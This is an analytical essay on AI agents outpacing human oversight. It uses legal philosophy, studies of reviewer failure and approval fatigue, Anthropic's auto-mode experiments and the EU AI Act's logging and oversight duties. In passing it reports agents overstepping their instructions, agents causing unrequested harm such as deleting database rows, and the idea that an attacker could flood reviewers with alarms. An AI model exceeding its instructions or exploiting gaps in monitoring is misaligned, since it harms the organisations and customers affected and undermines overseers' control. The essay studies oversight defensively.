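# Keeping shared governance standards meaningful when AI action outpaces human oversight

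## What makes a governance standard shared and publicly meaningful?

A governance standard is a stated requirement, in law or in a technical document, against which people judge conduct. Hygiene rules for restaurants are one example, and the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, contains many more. Such standards assume that somebody can find out what happened, compare it with the rule and announce whether the two agree. Drafters seldom had to spell this out. AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out actions in software or in the world, weaken that assumption because they can carry out thousands of actions before anyone has looked at the first.

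An action is one step by an agent that has an effect outside the AI model, usually a call to a tool or another computer system. Examples include sending a message and changing a file. When a chatbot only writes an answer, the reader still decides what to do with it, but an agent's action has already changed something.

In law, the word "agent" also means someone who acts for another person, the principal, and can bind that person within certain limits. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses the law of agency to analyze AI, but notes an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents in the legal sense. Agency law therefore does not by itself settle who is responsible for what the software did.

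People learn what an agent did mainly from its log, an automatic record of events in an AI system. The log doesn't show which events are breaches, meaning actions that violate the standard, so someone has to decide. An audit is a systematic check of conduct or practices against a standard, and it ends in a reported verdict. Auditors may work from logs, policy documents and interviews, and which of these they use matters a great deal.

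A person can oversee an agent in three ways. In per-action review, the person approves or rejects each action before it takes effect. This can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait, and the reviewer's attention lapses when there are many actions. A supervisor can instead let the agent run, watch what it does, and step in to pause or stop it. This avoids the wait but depends on the supervisor noticing the right thing at the right moment. In after-the-fact review, people examine records of actions that have already taken effect. They have time to think, but they can only prevent the same thing from happening again. With all three methods, coverage, the share of all actions that a person actually reviews, may be very small.

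### An example organisation

In a hypothetical example, an organisation runs 500 agents, each taking 40 actions an hour, day and night. A single agent acts every 90 seconds, and the organisation as a whole acts between five and six times a second, or 480,000 times a day. All the agents work under one rule: no personal data leaves the organisation without authorisation.

If one action in 10,000 breaches the rule, the organisation commits 48 breaches a day, or about 17,500 a year. It could still truthfully announce that 99.99 per cent of its agents' actions comply. This breach rate is only an assumption for the arithmetic. Nobody inside the organisation knows the real rate, and finding it out is a good part of the difficulty.

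### Four conditions

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that people in a working legal system not only predict what others will do but also use rules "as standards for the appraisal of their own and others' behaviour" (quoted in *Superintelligence and Law*, 2026). A standard is shared in this sense when an organisation, its customers, its competitors and a regulator can all use it to appraise conduct. It becomes a common benchmark when assessors apply it in the same way to everyone, so that their verdicts can be compared.

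A shared governance standard must meet four conditions to mean something to the public. The standard itself must be public. Different competent assessors must reach the same verdict on the same conduct. The verdict must reflect what the system did. People must also be able to contest the verdict, with consequences if they are right.

The ideas that standards should be public and that conduct should follow them both have a history in legal philosophy. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Lon Fuller told the story of King Rex, who wants to be a great lawgiver and fails. *Declaring Law* (Harmon, 2025) retells the story, describing Rex's rules as by turns incoherent, retroactive, self-contradictory and impossible to obey. Fuller drew eight requirements from these failures: rules must be general, public, prospective, intelligible, consistent, practicable and reasonably stable, and officials must apply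 them as announced. He called the last requirement congruence between official action and declared rule.

A secret rule can work quite well, so it isn't obvious why publicity matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) explains that laws both set requirements for citizens and tell officials what to do when citizens fail to comply. A secret law may still serve the second purpose. Similarly, the example organisation could keep its data rule confidential and have its engineers enforce it strictly, but the rule would not help customers hold the organisation to account.

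Congruence needs some adjustment to apply to AI standards. Fuller was concerned with officials who announce one rule and administer another. With AI standards, the official's role falls to whoever judges compliance, which may be a regulator, an auditor or the organisation certifying itself. If an auditor reads a well-drafted data policy and reports compliance while the agents are sending customer files abroad, the declared rule doesn't match its administration, much as under King Rex.

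This analogy has limits. Fuller wrote about states that govern people, and gave a moral reason for the eight requirements: judging people by unpublished or retrospective laws shows indifference to their "powers of self-determination". That reason extends to the people and firms that a standard binds or protects, but Fuller did not have software in mind. Hart denied that the requirements were moral. He called them rules of efficiency, which rules for effective poisoning could satisfy just as well. Hart's reading is enough here, because a rule that nobody can read, or that officials ignore, guides no one, whether or not it also wrongs anyone. But his objection also implies that a standard could meet all four conditions and still permit things it ought to forbid.

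Fuller also distinguished law from managerial direction, the detailed instructions a superior gives to get a task done. The example organisation's instructions to its own agents are managerial direction. Its data rule becomes a common benchmark only when other organisations are held to the same rule and outsiders can judge conduct by it.

Fuller's list does not include agreement between assessors. Fuller asked for clear wording, but readers can still disagree about how a clear sentence applies to a case. They might disagree about whether a postcode counts as personal data, or whether a file has "left" if it sits on a rented server in another country. One assessor might treat a standing contract with a courier as authorisation for every delivery address the agents send, while another might want authorisation for each transfer. The first could then report 48 breaches for the day and the second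 several thousand, even though they agree about what the agents did.

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how far trained people diverge when judging compliance. The researchers had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems of the kind that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Three legally trained assessors scored each excerpt from 1 to 5 for its probability of complying with one article of the Act. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Marino and colleagues call this moderate, and too low for strong conclusions. For one credit-scoring system, the scores were 1, 5 and 5. Two assessors with opposite leanings accounted for much of the spread, and agreement rises to 0.786 without them, which suggests that training and calibration could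 narrow the gap. The assessors included law students, and all of them judged from a short text, whereas a working assessor could also read source code and question staff. This fuller evidence might bring verdicts closer together, or it might give assessors more to disagree about.

Agreement alone is not enough either, because assessors can agree and still be wrong. In the same study, o3 mini, one of ten language models tested as assessors, scored compliance higher than the median human expert in 54.2 per cent of excerpts and lower in only 1.7 per cent. If an industry relied on such a model, its verdicts would be comparable, but where they differed from the experts' verdicts, they would almost always be more lenient.

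Online tools for checking compliance with the AI Act have trouble with both agreement and tracking. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve of them, one of which drew an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Typically a developer fills in a questionnaire about a system and receives a report. The study found that results were inconsistent and irreproducible, and that the tools lacked checks on what users enter. The verdict therefore tracks the system only as far as the developer's answers are right, and the paper warns of a "false sense of compliance". Both studies concern descriptions of systems. Judging one action under a narrow rule may well be easier, but it would still depend on a record of that action.

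Fuller's list includes little about contesting a verdict. Waldron, in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, argues that it therefore leaves out an important part of the rule of law, and adds a second list: a hearing before an impartial tribunal, the right to present evidence and confront witnesses, reasons that respond to the arguments, and some right of appeal. Waldron says these are what people usually have in mind when they call for the rule of law. Detainees at Guantanamo Bay, for example, wanted a hearing. Waldron's list concerns penalties and serious losses that a government imposes, so applying all of it to a dispute over one misdirected email would be excessive, but its core still applies. An organisation that an auditor has wrongly accused needs a way to challenge the verdict and have it corrected if they are right, and so does a customer whose data was sent out under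 a verdict of "compliant".

### How the action of agents strains the conditions

Human work comes in units that suit judgement, such as a signed contract or a closed set of accounts, but continuous action has no such breaks. Suppose one of the 500 agents sends a series of small queries to an outside analysis service overnight. One query includes a birth year, another a postcode, and a third a rare occupation. Each detail alone may not be personal data, but together they identify a customer. An assessor would then find no breach when judging each query separately, but a serious one when judging the whole night's queries together.

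*Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026), a conceptual paper on agents that act at machine speed, describes drift, in which many decisions that are each defensible in isolation together lead to an outcome nobody intended. The paper draws on older research into industrial accidents, which traced disasters to interactions between parts more than to single failures. It does not measure how often agents drift, but its reasoning is sound. It implies that a standard for continuous action has to specify which stretch of conduct is being judged. Otherwise, two competent assessors can judge different stretches and disagree without either making a mistake.

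Agents also act across systems and organisations, so often no single actor carries out the whole action and no single record contains it. Suppose one agent summarises a customer's complaint, a second forwards the summary to a supplier, and the supplier's own agent submits it to a translation service that stores everything it receives. A company the customer has never heard of now has the customer's name. The organisation's log shows a routine message to an approved supplier, and the supplier's log shows a routine translation request. Only someone with both logs can see the breach. To know whether anyone authorised the last step, that person also needs the delegation chain, the sequence of people and agents through which authority for an action passed. The customer has no obvious party to complain to, and Waldron's right to confront witnesses is of little use when the evidence is split between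 companies that have no obligation to answer to the customer.

The third strain is timing. Agents work faster than the people who oversee them and at different hours, so people often judge an action only after it has taken effect. If an agent leaks a file at one in the morning and a reviewer opens the log at nine, the organisation's agents will have taken another 160,000 actions in between, including 16 more breaches at the assumed rate. *Delegation Without Living Governance* cites Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, for the principle that feedback controls a system only if observation and response come in time. It concludes that rules fixed in advance and accountability after the event "fail structurally".

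Courts have always judged people after they act, and the prospect of that judgement still restrains them. With AI agents, more can happen between a breach and the verdict on it, and by then there may be no remedy left. For example, a wrong payment can often be recovered, but data can't be taken back once a stranger has copied it.

The natural response to the timing problem is to put an automated reviewer between the agent and the outside world. This software judges actions before a person does, or in place of one. Using it can make the standard less public, because the rule in force becomes whatever the reviewer's settings block or allow. If those settings are confidential, customers can read the sentence about personal data without knowing the rule actually applied to their data.

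### A different problem from slow legislation

The strains described above remain even when a rule is up to date. Nothing in the example organisation's rule is obsolete, and everyone involved may understand and support it. This differs from the older complaint, often fair, that legislatures move slowly and so statutes describe outdated technology. The remedy there is a new or better rule.

*Delegation Without Living Governance* conflates the two problems when it objects that a rule written in 2024 cannot anticipate what an agent will decide in 2026. A general rule, such as a ban on unauthorised transfers of personal data, does not have to anticipate particular decisions, and generality is the first requirement for law on Fuller's list. The paper's other objection, that agents make thousands of decisions in sequences no committee can reconstruct, is stronger.

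Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that technical standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, specify what compliant systems and processes should look like but do not address whether institutions can verify compliance in practice. Authority can then be "formally asserted and practically unverifiable". Even if a legislature turned the example organisation's rule into a well-worded law, someone would still have to find 48 breaches among 480,000 actions every day.

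## Can people still review what AI systems do, action by action?

Suppose the example organisation employs twenty reviewers, who each check 60 actions an hour for eight hours. Together they check 9,600 of the day's 480,000 actions, or 2 per cent. If they choose actions at random, they will come across about one of the 48 breaches, and the other 47 or so will go unreviewed.

Reviewing every action at the same pace would take 1,000 reviewers a day, two for every agent. Per-action review would also require them to work around the clock, because the agents wait for each verdict. The agents produce 20,000 actions an hour, so about 333 reviewers would have to be on duty at any time. With only twenty on duty, the agents could take 1,200 actions an hour, 6 per cent of their normal rate. An organisation might accept that for a few agents doing delicate work, but slowing all 500 that much would defeat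 most of the purpose of having them.

### Noticing in time

Even a reviewer who looks at the right action may look too late. Review prevents harm only if people notice a breach, decide what to do and intervene before the harm becomes irreversible.

Whether people can meet this condition depends heavily on the kind of action. A reviewer who opens the log at nine in the morning may still be able to recall a payment made overnight, but nobody can stop a customer file that has already been emailed, so a person would have to approve it beforehand. The organisation can also give reviewers more time by holding outgoing files in a queue for an hour, but this delays every legitimate file, and somebody still has to be available to review them during that hour.

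Reviewers need more than speed to oversee an AI system. A primer from the Social Science Research Council, which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, lists knowledge of the system, the ability to see its actions and control over its behaviour alongside timely intervention. A supervisor may notice within seconds that a supplier's agent is passing on customer names but have no way to stop it.

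### What reviewers catch

The arithmetic so far assumes that reviewers recognise a breach when they see one. Anthropic tested this in a study of Claude Code, its programming agent. Claude Code used to ask its user for permission before running many commands. In "auto mode", an automated reviewer judges them instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares the two kinds of review.

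The company hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent, and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Auto mode blocked 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only six that auto mode let through, so using both would have caught 943, hardly more than auto mode alone.

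The testers also got worse during a session. They blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Testers in somebody else's codebase have little to lose, and approving everything is the quickest way to finish a paid task. Programmers might be more careful with their own work. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a real breach may look like a routine query that includes a birth year. The 13.6 per cent could therefore be too low or too high for other settings. The artificial setting explains the decline over a session less well, because it was the same at the beginning and the end. However, testers who got through fifty prompts may have been hastier from the start.

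Anthropic also reports that, in ordinary use of Claude Code, users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts concern harmless commands and an attentive reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. The two rates don't measure the same thing, since people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety, but the rates do suggest that users read plans.

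Anthropic compared actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their work and their caution. The comparison also included only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, the percentages will differ even when the risk is the same.

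Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when it runs with fewer interruptions, so an independent replication of the experiment would be useful. How well an automated reviewer performs on other kinds of action is a separate question. Human reviewers did badly enough in the experiment that human review would still look inadequate even if the result were off by a fairly large amount.

In the example organisation, the twenty reviewers see 0.96 breaches a day. If they catch 13.6 per cent of those, they find about one breach a week, of the 336 that occur. Each reviewer makes 480 checks a day, far beyond the fifty prompts after which the testers' catch rate had fallen, so 5 per cent may be the fairer figure, which would mean finding one breach every three weeks. Even at the higher rate, 1,000 reviewers checking every action would find only six or seven of the day's 48 breaches.

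### Fatigue and misplaced confidence

Approval fatigue is the tendency of people who face many requests to stop paying close attention to what they approve. It is hard to resist when breaches are rare. In the example, a reviewer who checks 480 actions a day, with one breach in 10,000 actions, meets a breach about once in 21 working days, and approving everything is correct on all the other days.

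Many Claude Code users had stopped approving commands one by one before Anthropic changed the default. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written standing rules that let some commands run without asking for permission, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed.

A related weakness is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. Per-action review also makes correction harder, since approving takes one click but refusing usually means finding out what the agent was trying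 to do. Article 14 of the AI Act expects people who oversee high-risk systems to stay alert to automation bias, but being aware of the bias doesn't remove it.

People may also fail to notice that they have stopped checking properly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal, although the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. The programmers resolved 28 of the 71 defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. If an organisation treats a reviewer's confident sign-off as evidence of compliance, its verdicts may barely reflect what its agents did.

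The order of the tasks also mattered. The programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single correct result may be enough to make people less watchful again. The second group contained only six people, so the exact rates mean little, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

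Some findings are more encouraging. Programmers who rated themselves advanced caught 57 per cent of the hidden defects, against 17 per cent for beginners, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Detection also rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, after participants saw how their first three solutions had fared. That improvement could be due to practice as well as feedback. Still, an organisation could plant known breaches among the items its reviewers check and tell them afterwards what they missed, which would at least let it measure their catch rate.

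Careful review takes time, however. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. If the twenty reviewers needed 10.8 minutes per check, their coverage would fall from 2 per cent to under 0.2 per cent, although the comparison is loose because a programming task is much larger than a single agent action.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem grows over the years because "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the work of the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice as a system does more by itself, and so become less able to step in when it fails. Someone who no longer writes data transfers by hand, for example, gradually becomes worse at spotting a strange one. They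 also fear a feedback loop, because developers train models on human feedback, which can include careless approvals. Their remedies include deliberate pauses at important points, rotation of reviewers, and work that maintains reviewers' own skills. Much of the evidence in this position paper comes from older automation or from studies of chatbots, so it remains uncertain how quickly people who oversee agents lose their skills.

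### From approving to supervising

People who use agents a lot tend to change how they oversee them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, when manual approval was still the default, analyses millions of interactions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code behind them approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts work until it stops.)

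Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, though experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Users' reasons for interrupting matter more for governance. The most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, hanging or doing too much (17 per cent). These reasons are about getting the task finished, and a user who watches an agent closely for that purpose may never check whether it is sending personal data to the wrong place.

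Supervision also becomes harder as the number of agents grows. If the twenty reviewers became supervisors and split the 500 agents between them, each would watch 25 agents and see a new action every 3.6 seconds. They could perhaps follow the general course of the work, but they could hardly follow the contents of each message.

Anthropic concludes from its February data that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. Anthropic is an interested party because it would be subject to such rules, but the evidence on fatigue supports its conclusion about approvals. The test it proposes for regulators is difficult to turn into a common benchmark, because two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether a supervisor with 25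 agents was in a position to intervene, while any assessor can check whether somebody clicked "approve".

### When oversight becomes reassurance

Requiring human review can itself do harm if people cannot do the reviewing. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents, that call for people to oversee government algorithms, such as the risk scores that American judges see before deciding whether to release a defendant. Most of the evidence it reviews suggests that people cannot do what these policies ask. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but typically for the worse, for instance by detaining people whose scores favored release. Training reduces automation bias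 but does not eliminate it.

Green's second argument is that the policies legitimise flawed systems. Because a person is nominally in charge, officials and the public feel safe adopting a tool they would otherwise distrust. When the tool fails, its operator gets the blame. After a faulty facial recognition match led Detroit police to wrongly arrest a man, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators for sloppy work, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green argues that those who chose to use the system bore more of the responsibility.

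The example organisation could get the same kind of cover with little effort. It could announce that trained staff review its agents' actions, which would be true at 2 per cent coverage, without telling customers anything about the other 98 per cent. If a reviewer had passed a file that leaked, the organisation could discipline the reviewer.

Green's evidence comes from algorithms that advise on decisions about individuals, where nobody can know at the time whether the advice is right. Reviewers might do better at checking whether a file went to an unauthorised address, which is often a clearer question. Green also cites a contrary evaluation, in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But the argument about legitimacy does not depend entirely on reviewers failing, because Green argues that even excellent reviewers would make it easier to defend a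 system that should not be in use at all.

Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify it in writing, show evidence that people can oversee it as proposed, and obtain approval through a public review. In the example, the organisation would have to measure its reviewers' catch rate before relying on them.

Some financial regulators have reached a similar view. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reports that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider human oversight of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They want financial institutions to allocate responsibility for the integrity of the whole process instead, as those institutions would have done before the technology arrived.

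Members of a Bank of England discussion forum had raised similar doubts in February. They thought that keeping a human in the loop might become "increasingly strained" as firms adopt agents, according to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). The June minutes show a workshop group in the same forum treating human involvement as one feature among several, alongside adversarial testing and auditable documentation of decisions. That month the Financial Stability Board also opened a consultation on twelve "sound practices" for adopting AI, addressed to senior managers, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026).

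These are remarks by officials, and none of them is binding. Making a senior manager answerable for the whole process addresses Green's complaint that blame lands on the most junior person involved, but it doesn't help the manager find which 48 of yesterday's 480,000 actions were breaches.

### Where human review still helps

People should still review what AI systems do. The evidence that they review poorly comes mostly from long runs of similar, mostly harmless items, and they may do better with plans, rare high-stakes actions, and exceptions.

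A reviewer can stop a bad plan before any agent acts on it, which meets the timing condition. A plan also covers many actions. If each plan in the example governed 100 actions, the agents would produce 4,800 plans a day, and the twenty reviewers would have two minutes for each. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they already work partly this way. The developers set limits in advance and planned jointly with their agents, besides monitoring them and reviewing the results.

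The weakness of plan review is that the agent may not follow the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. A plan to "analyse customer records with the approved service" would look fine to most reviewers, and it would also accurately describe the night when a series of small queries identified a customer.

Reviewers could also check only the actions that nobody can undo. In a sample of nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, Anthropic found that only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. In the example, that share would be 3,840 actions a day, and the twenty reviewers, spread over three shifts, could spend two and a half minutes on each. The estimate is rough because a model classified individual actions with limited context, and because nearly half the sample came from software engineering,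 where people can often restore an earlier version. An email to a customer counted as irreversible, so an organisation whose agents write to customers all day would have a far higher share. Even at 0.8 per cent, each reviewer would face 192 requests a shift, enough for fatigue to set in.

Anthropic's August article still recommends that users themselves review important changes to production systems. An earlier engineering post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the automated reviewer missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. It says that someone who carefully approves every action by hand would arguably be worse off using the automated reviewer instead. The August experiment suggests that few people stay that careful for long, but a specialist who reviews three database changes a week may find it easier than a tester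 on the fiftieth prompt.

Exceptions are the cases that software or the agent itself flags for a person to review. Claude Code, for example, returns to manual approval after auto mode has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The person then knows that something is unusual, whereas the programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues seldom knew this when they missed a defect. The number of exceptions has to stay small, though. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer's attention as a limited resource that runs down with use, and shows that sending too many cases to a person can reduce safety. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with alarms. Failing to flag an action is harder to notice, because the reviewer never sees the actions that the software wrongly classifies as normal. In Anthropic's experiment, the software missed 116 of 1,053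 clearly dangerous commands this way.

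## What do current laws and official frameworks require of oversight and records?

The AI Act requires automatic logs, human oversight, monitoring after release and reports of serious incidents, but only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Most of these duties will not apply until December 2027 or later. Official bodies in Singapore, the United States and China have begun to write guidance and standards specifically for agents.

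The Act divides its duties mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its professional work. The example organisation is a deployer if it buys its 500 agents, and both a provider and a deployer if it builds them.

### Which agents are high-risk

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its purpose. In lifts, toys, vehicles and similar products, an AI safety component is high-risk if the product needs a third-party assessment, as the law firm Skadden explains in *AI Act Update* (2026). Annex III of the Act lists sensitive purposes, including employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing. A system with one of these purposes can still be exempt if it poses no significant risk,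 for example because it does not materially influence a decision.

An agent's speed and lack of supervision do not determine whether it falls into this category. The example organisation's agents handle complaints and write to suppliers, which are not purposes of this kind, so they would probably fall outside the category even if they leaked customer data every day. Data protection law would still apply to the leaks, but the AI Act's articles on logging and oversight would not. Those articles would apply if the organisation used the same software to screen job applicants.

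The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) could bring many more agents into the high-risk category. The guidelines classify a system by the purpose its provider describes in instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the marketing promoted them. Many agents are sold as general assistants, so their providers would have to clearly exclude high-risk uses or accept the high-risk duties. However, the guidelines are not binding, and providers first assess their own systems, under the supervision of national authorities.

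Providers also can't avoid the high-risk category by dividing a decision among several agents. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high risk* (2026), the guidelines treat agents that feed data to a decision-making system as part of one system. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the category either, because human oversight is a condition of compliance and doesn't affect classification.

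The Act does not cover research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. It also places no deployer duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so someone whose private agent sends messages all night has no duty under the Act to keep its log.

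### What the logs must contain

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after release, and monitor its daily operation. The requirement can be met however fast the system acts, because software does the recording.

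The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. One provider might record every tool call with its contents, while another records only that an agent contacted an approved service. Both could argue that they comply, but only from the first log could a reviewer see that the agent had identified a customer through many small queries over one night.

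Technical standards are supposed to narrow this choice. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre expected them to define a minimum set of log entries, including timestamps, software versions and user actions (*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, 2024). The draft logging standard was still out for consultation in July 2026, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026).

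Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* quotes the duty for providers, and the European Commission's edition of *Article 26* contains the duty for deployers. In six months, the example organisation's agents take about 88 million actions, including about 8,800 breaches at the assumed rate. If a customer discovers a leak in the seventh month, the organisation may already have lawfully deleted the evidence.

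The phrase "under their control" creates a problem when agents work across several companies. If a supplier's agent passes a customer's name to a translation service, the key record is in the supplier's log. Article 26 requires deployers to cooperate with the authorities but doesn't give one deployer access to another's log. If the supplier's agent is not high-risk, the supplier may not have to keep a log.

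### Effective oversight without a number

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies, interpret its output and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

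The article requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". An agent that acts more independently should therefore have stronger oversight, but the article gives no way to calculate how much stronger. It also does not specify what share of actions a person must review, how many agents one person may supervise, or how quickly anyone must respond.

If the example organisation's agents were high-risk, it could point to twenty trained reviewers, a working stop button and 2 per cent coverage. Two assessors could apply the same article to these facts and disagree. One might call the oversight effective because the reviewers can halt any agent, while the other might object that they miss nearly all of the breaches.

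There are good reasons not to set a fixed coverage rate in law. A rate that suits a system for scoring loan applications might be useless for one that controls machinery. A fixed rate would also encourage organisations to count clicks, and the evidence on approval fatigue suggests that many of those clicks would mean little. It is better to require effective oversight than merely to require oversight, but assessors then need a way to measure effectiveness. The Joint Research Centre expected technical standards to specify how providers should test whether people can prevent harm.

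Article 14 contains one exact requirement. When a system identifies someone biometrically, the deployer may not act on the result until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is per-action review with full coverage. European or national lawmakers can lift the rule for police, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Anyone can check whether two people signed, but the signatures do not prove that they looked carefully. The requirement is practical where identifications are few and each one matters. If it applied to every action in the example, the organisation would need 2,000 reviewers a day.

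Article 26 requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but lets them organise their own staff. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. The two articles describe the human overseer and the abilities they need, so McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, is a little unfair to complain that nobody says who the overseer is or how to carry out and enforce the requirement. But the articles do not specify how an inspector would recognise inadequate oversight.

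### Monitoring and incident reports

*Article 72*, in the European Commission's edition, requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime, to evaluate "continuous compliance". Where relevant, providers must also analyse how a system interacts with other AI systems. This could cover a failure between two agents that a check of either one alone would miss.

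The article refers to continuous compliance but doesn't specify how often the provider must analyse the data. A provider could have a monitoring system whether it does so hourly or quarterly. The Act's explanatory *Recital 155* mentions corrective action "in a timely manner" without defining the phrase. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for monitoring plans, which might settle the matter.

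*Article 73*, in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act, sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Providers must report an incident to the national authority immediately after establishing a causal link to the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after they or the deployer become aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers may submit an incomplete first report if a full one follows. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

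These deadlines start when somebody becomes aware of the incident. In the example, the reviewers miss about 47 of each day's 48 breaches, so no deadline would start for those, however serious. An organisation that searches its logs thoroughly will have more to report than one that hardly looks. If authorities compared organisations by how many incidents they report, they might penalise the more careful one.

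Agents may also keep working while their organisation prepares a report. The example organisation's agents take 7.2 million actions in 15 days. Article 26 limits this danger by requiring deployers to suspend a system they have reason to consider risky, but this duty also depends on someone noticing the problem.

A provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before it changes the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. This is a sensible precaution for agents, because an engineer who corrects an agent's instructions may remove the only explanation of what went wrong.

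It remains unclear which failures are serious enough to report. The definition includes breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, so a leak of personal data might qualify. The Commission consulted on draft guidance in September 2025 but had not published a final version as of summer 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

### When the duties begin

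The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for the purposes in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms.

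The postponement covers the sections that contain Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26. The articles on monitoring and incident reports are in a different chapter, but they also concern high-risk systems. The rules that define those systems do not apply yet, so in practice none of these duties do either.

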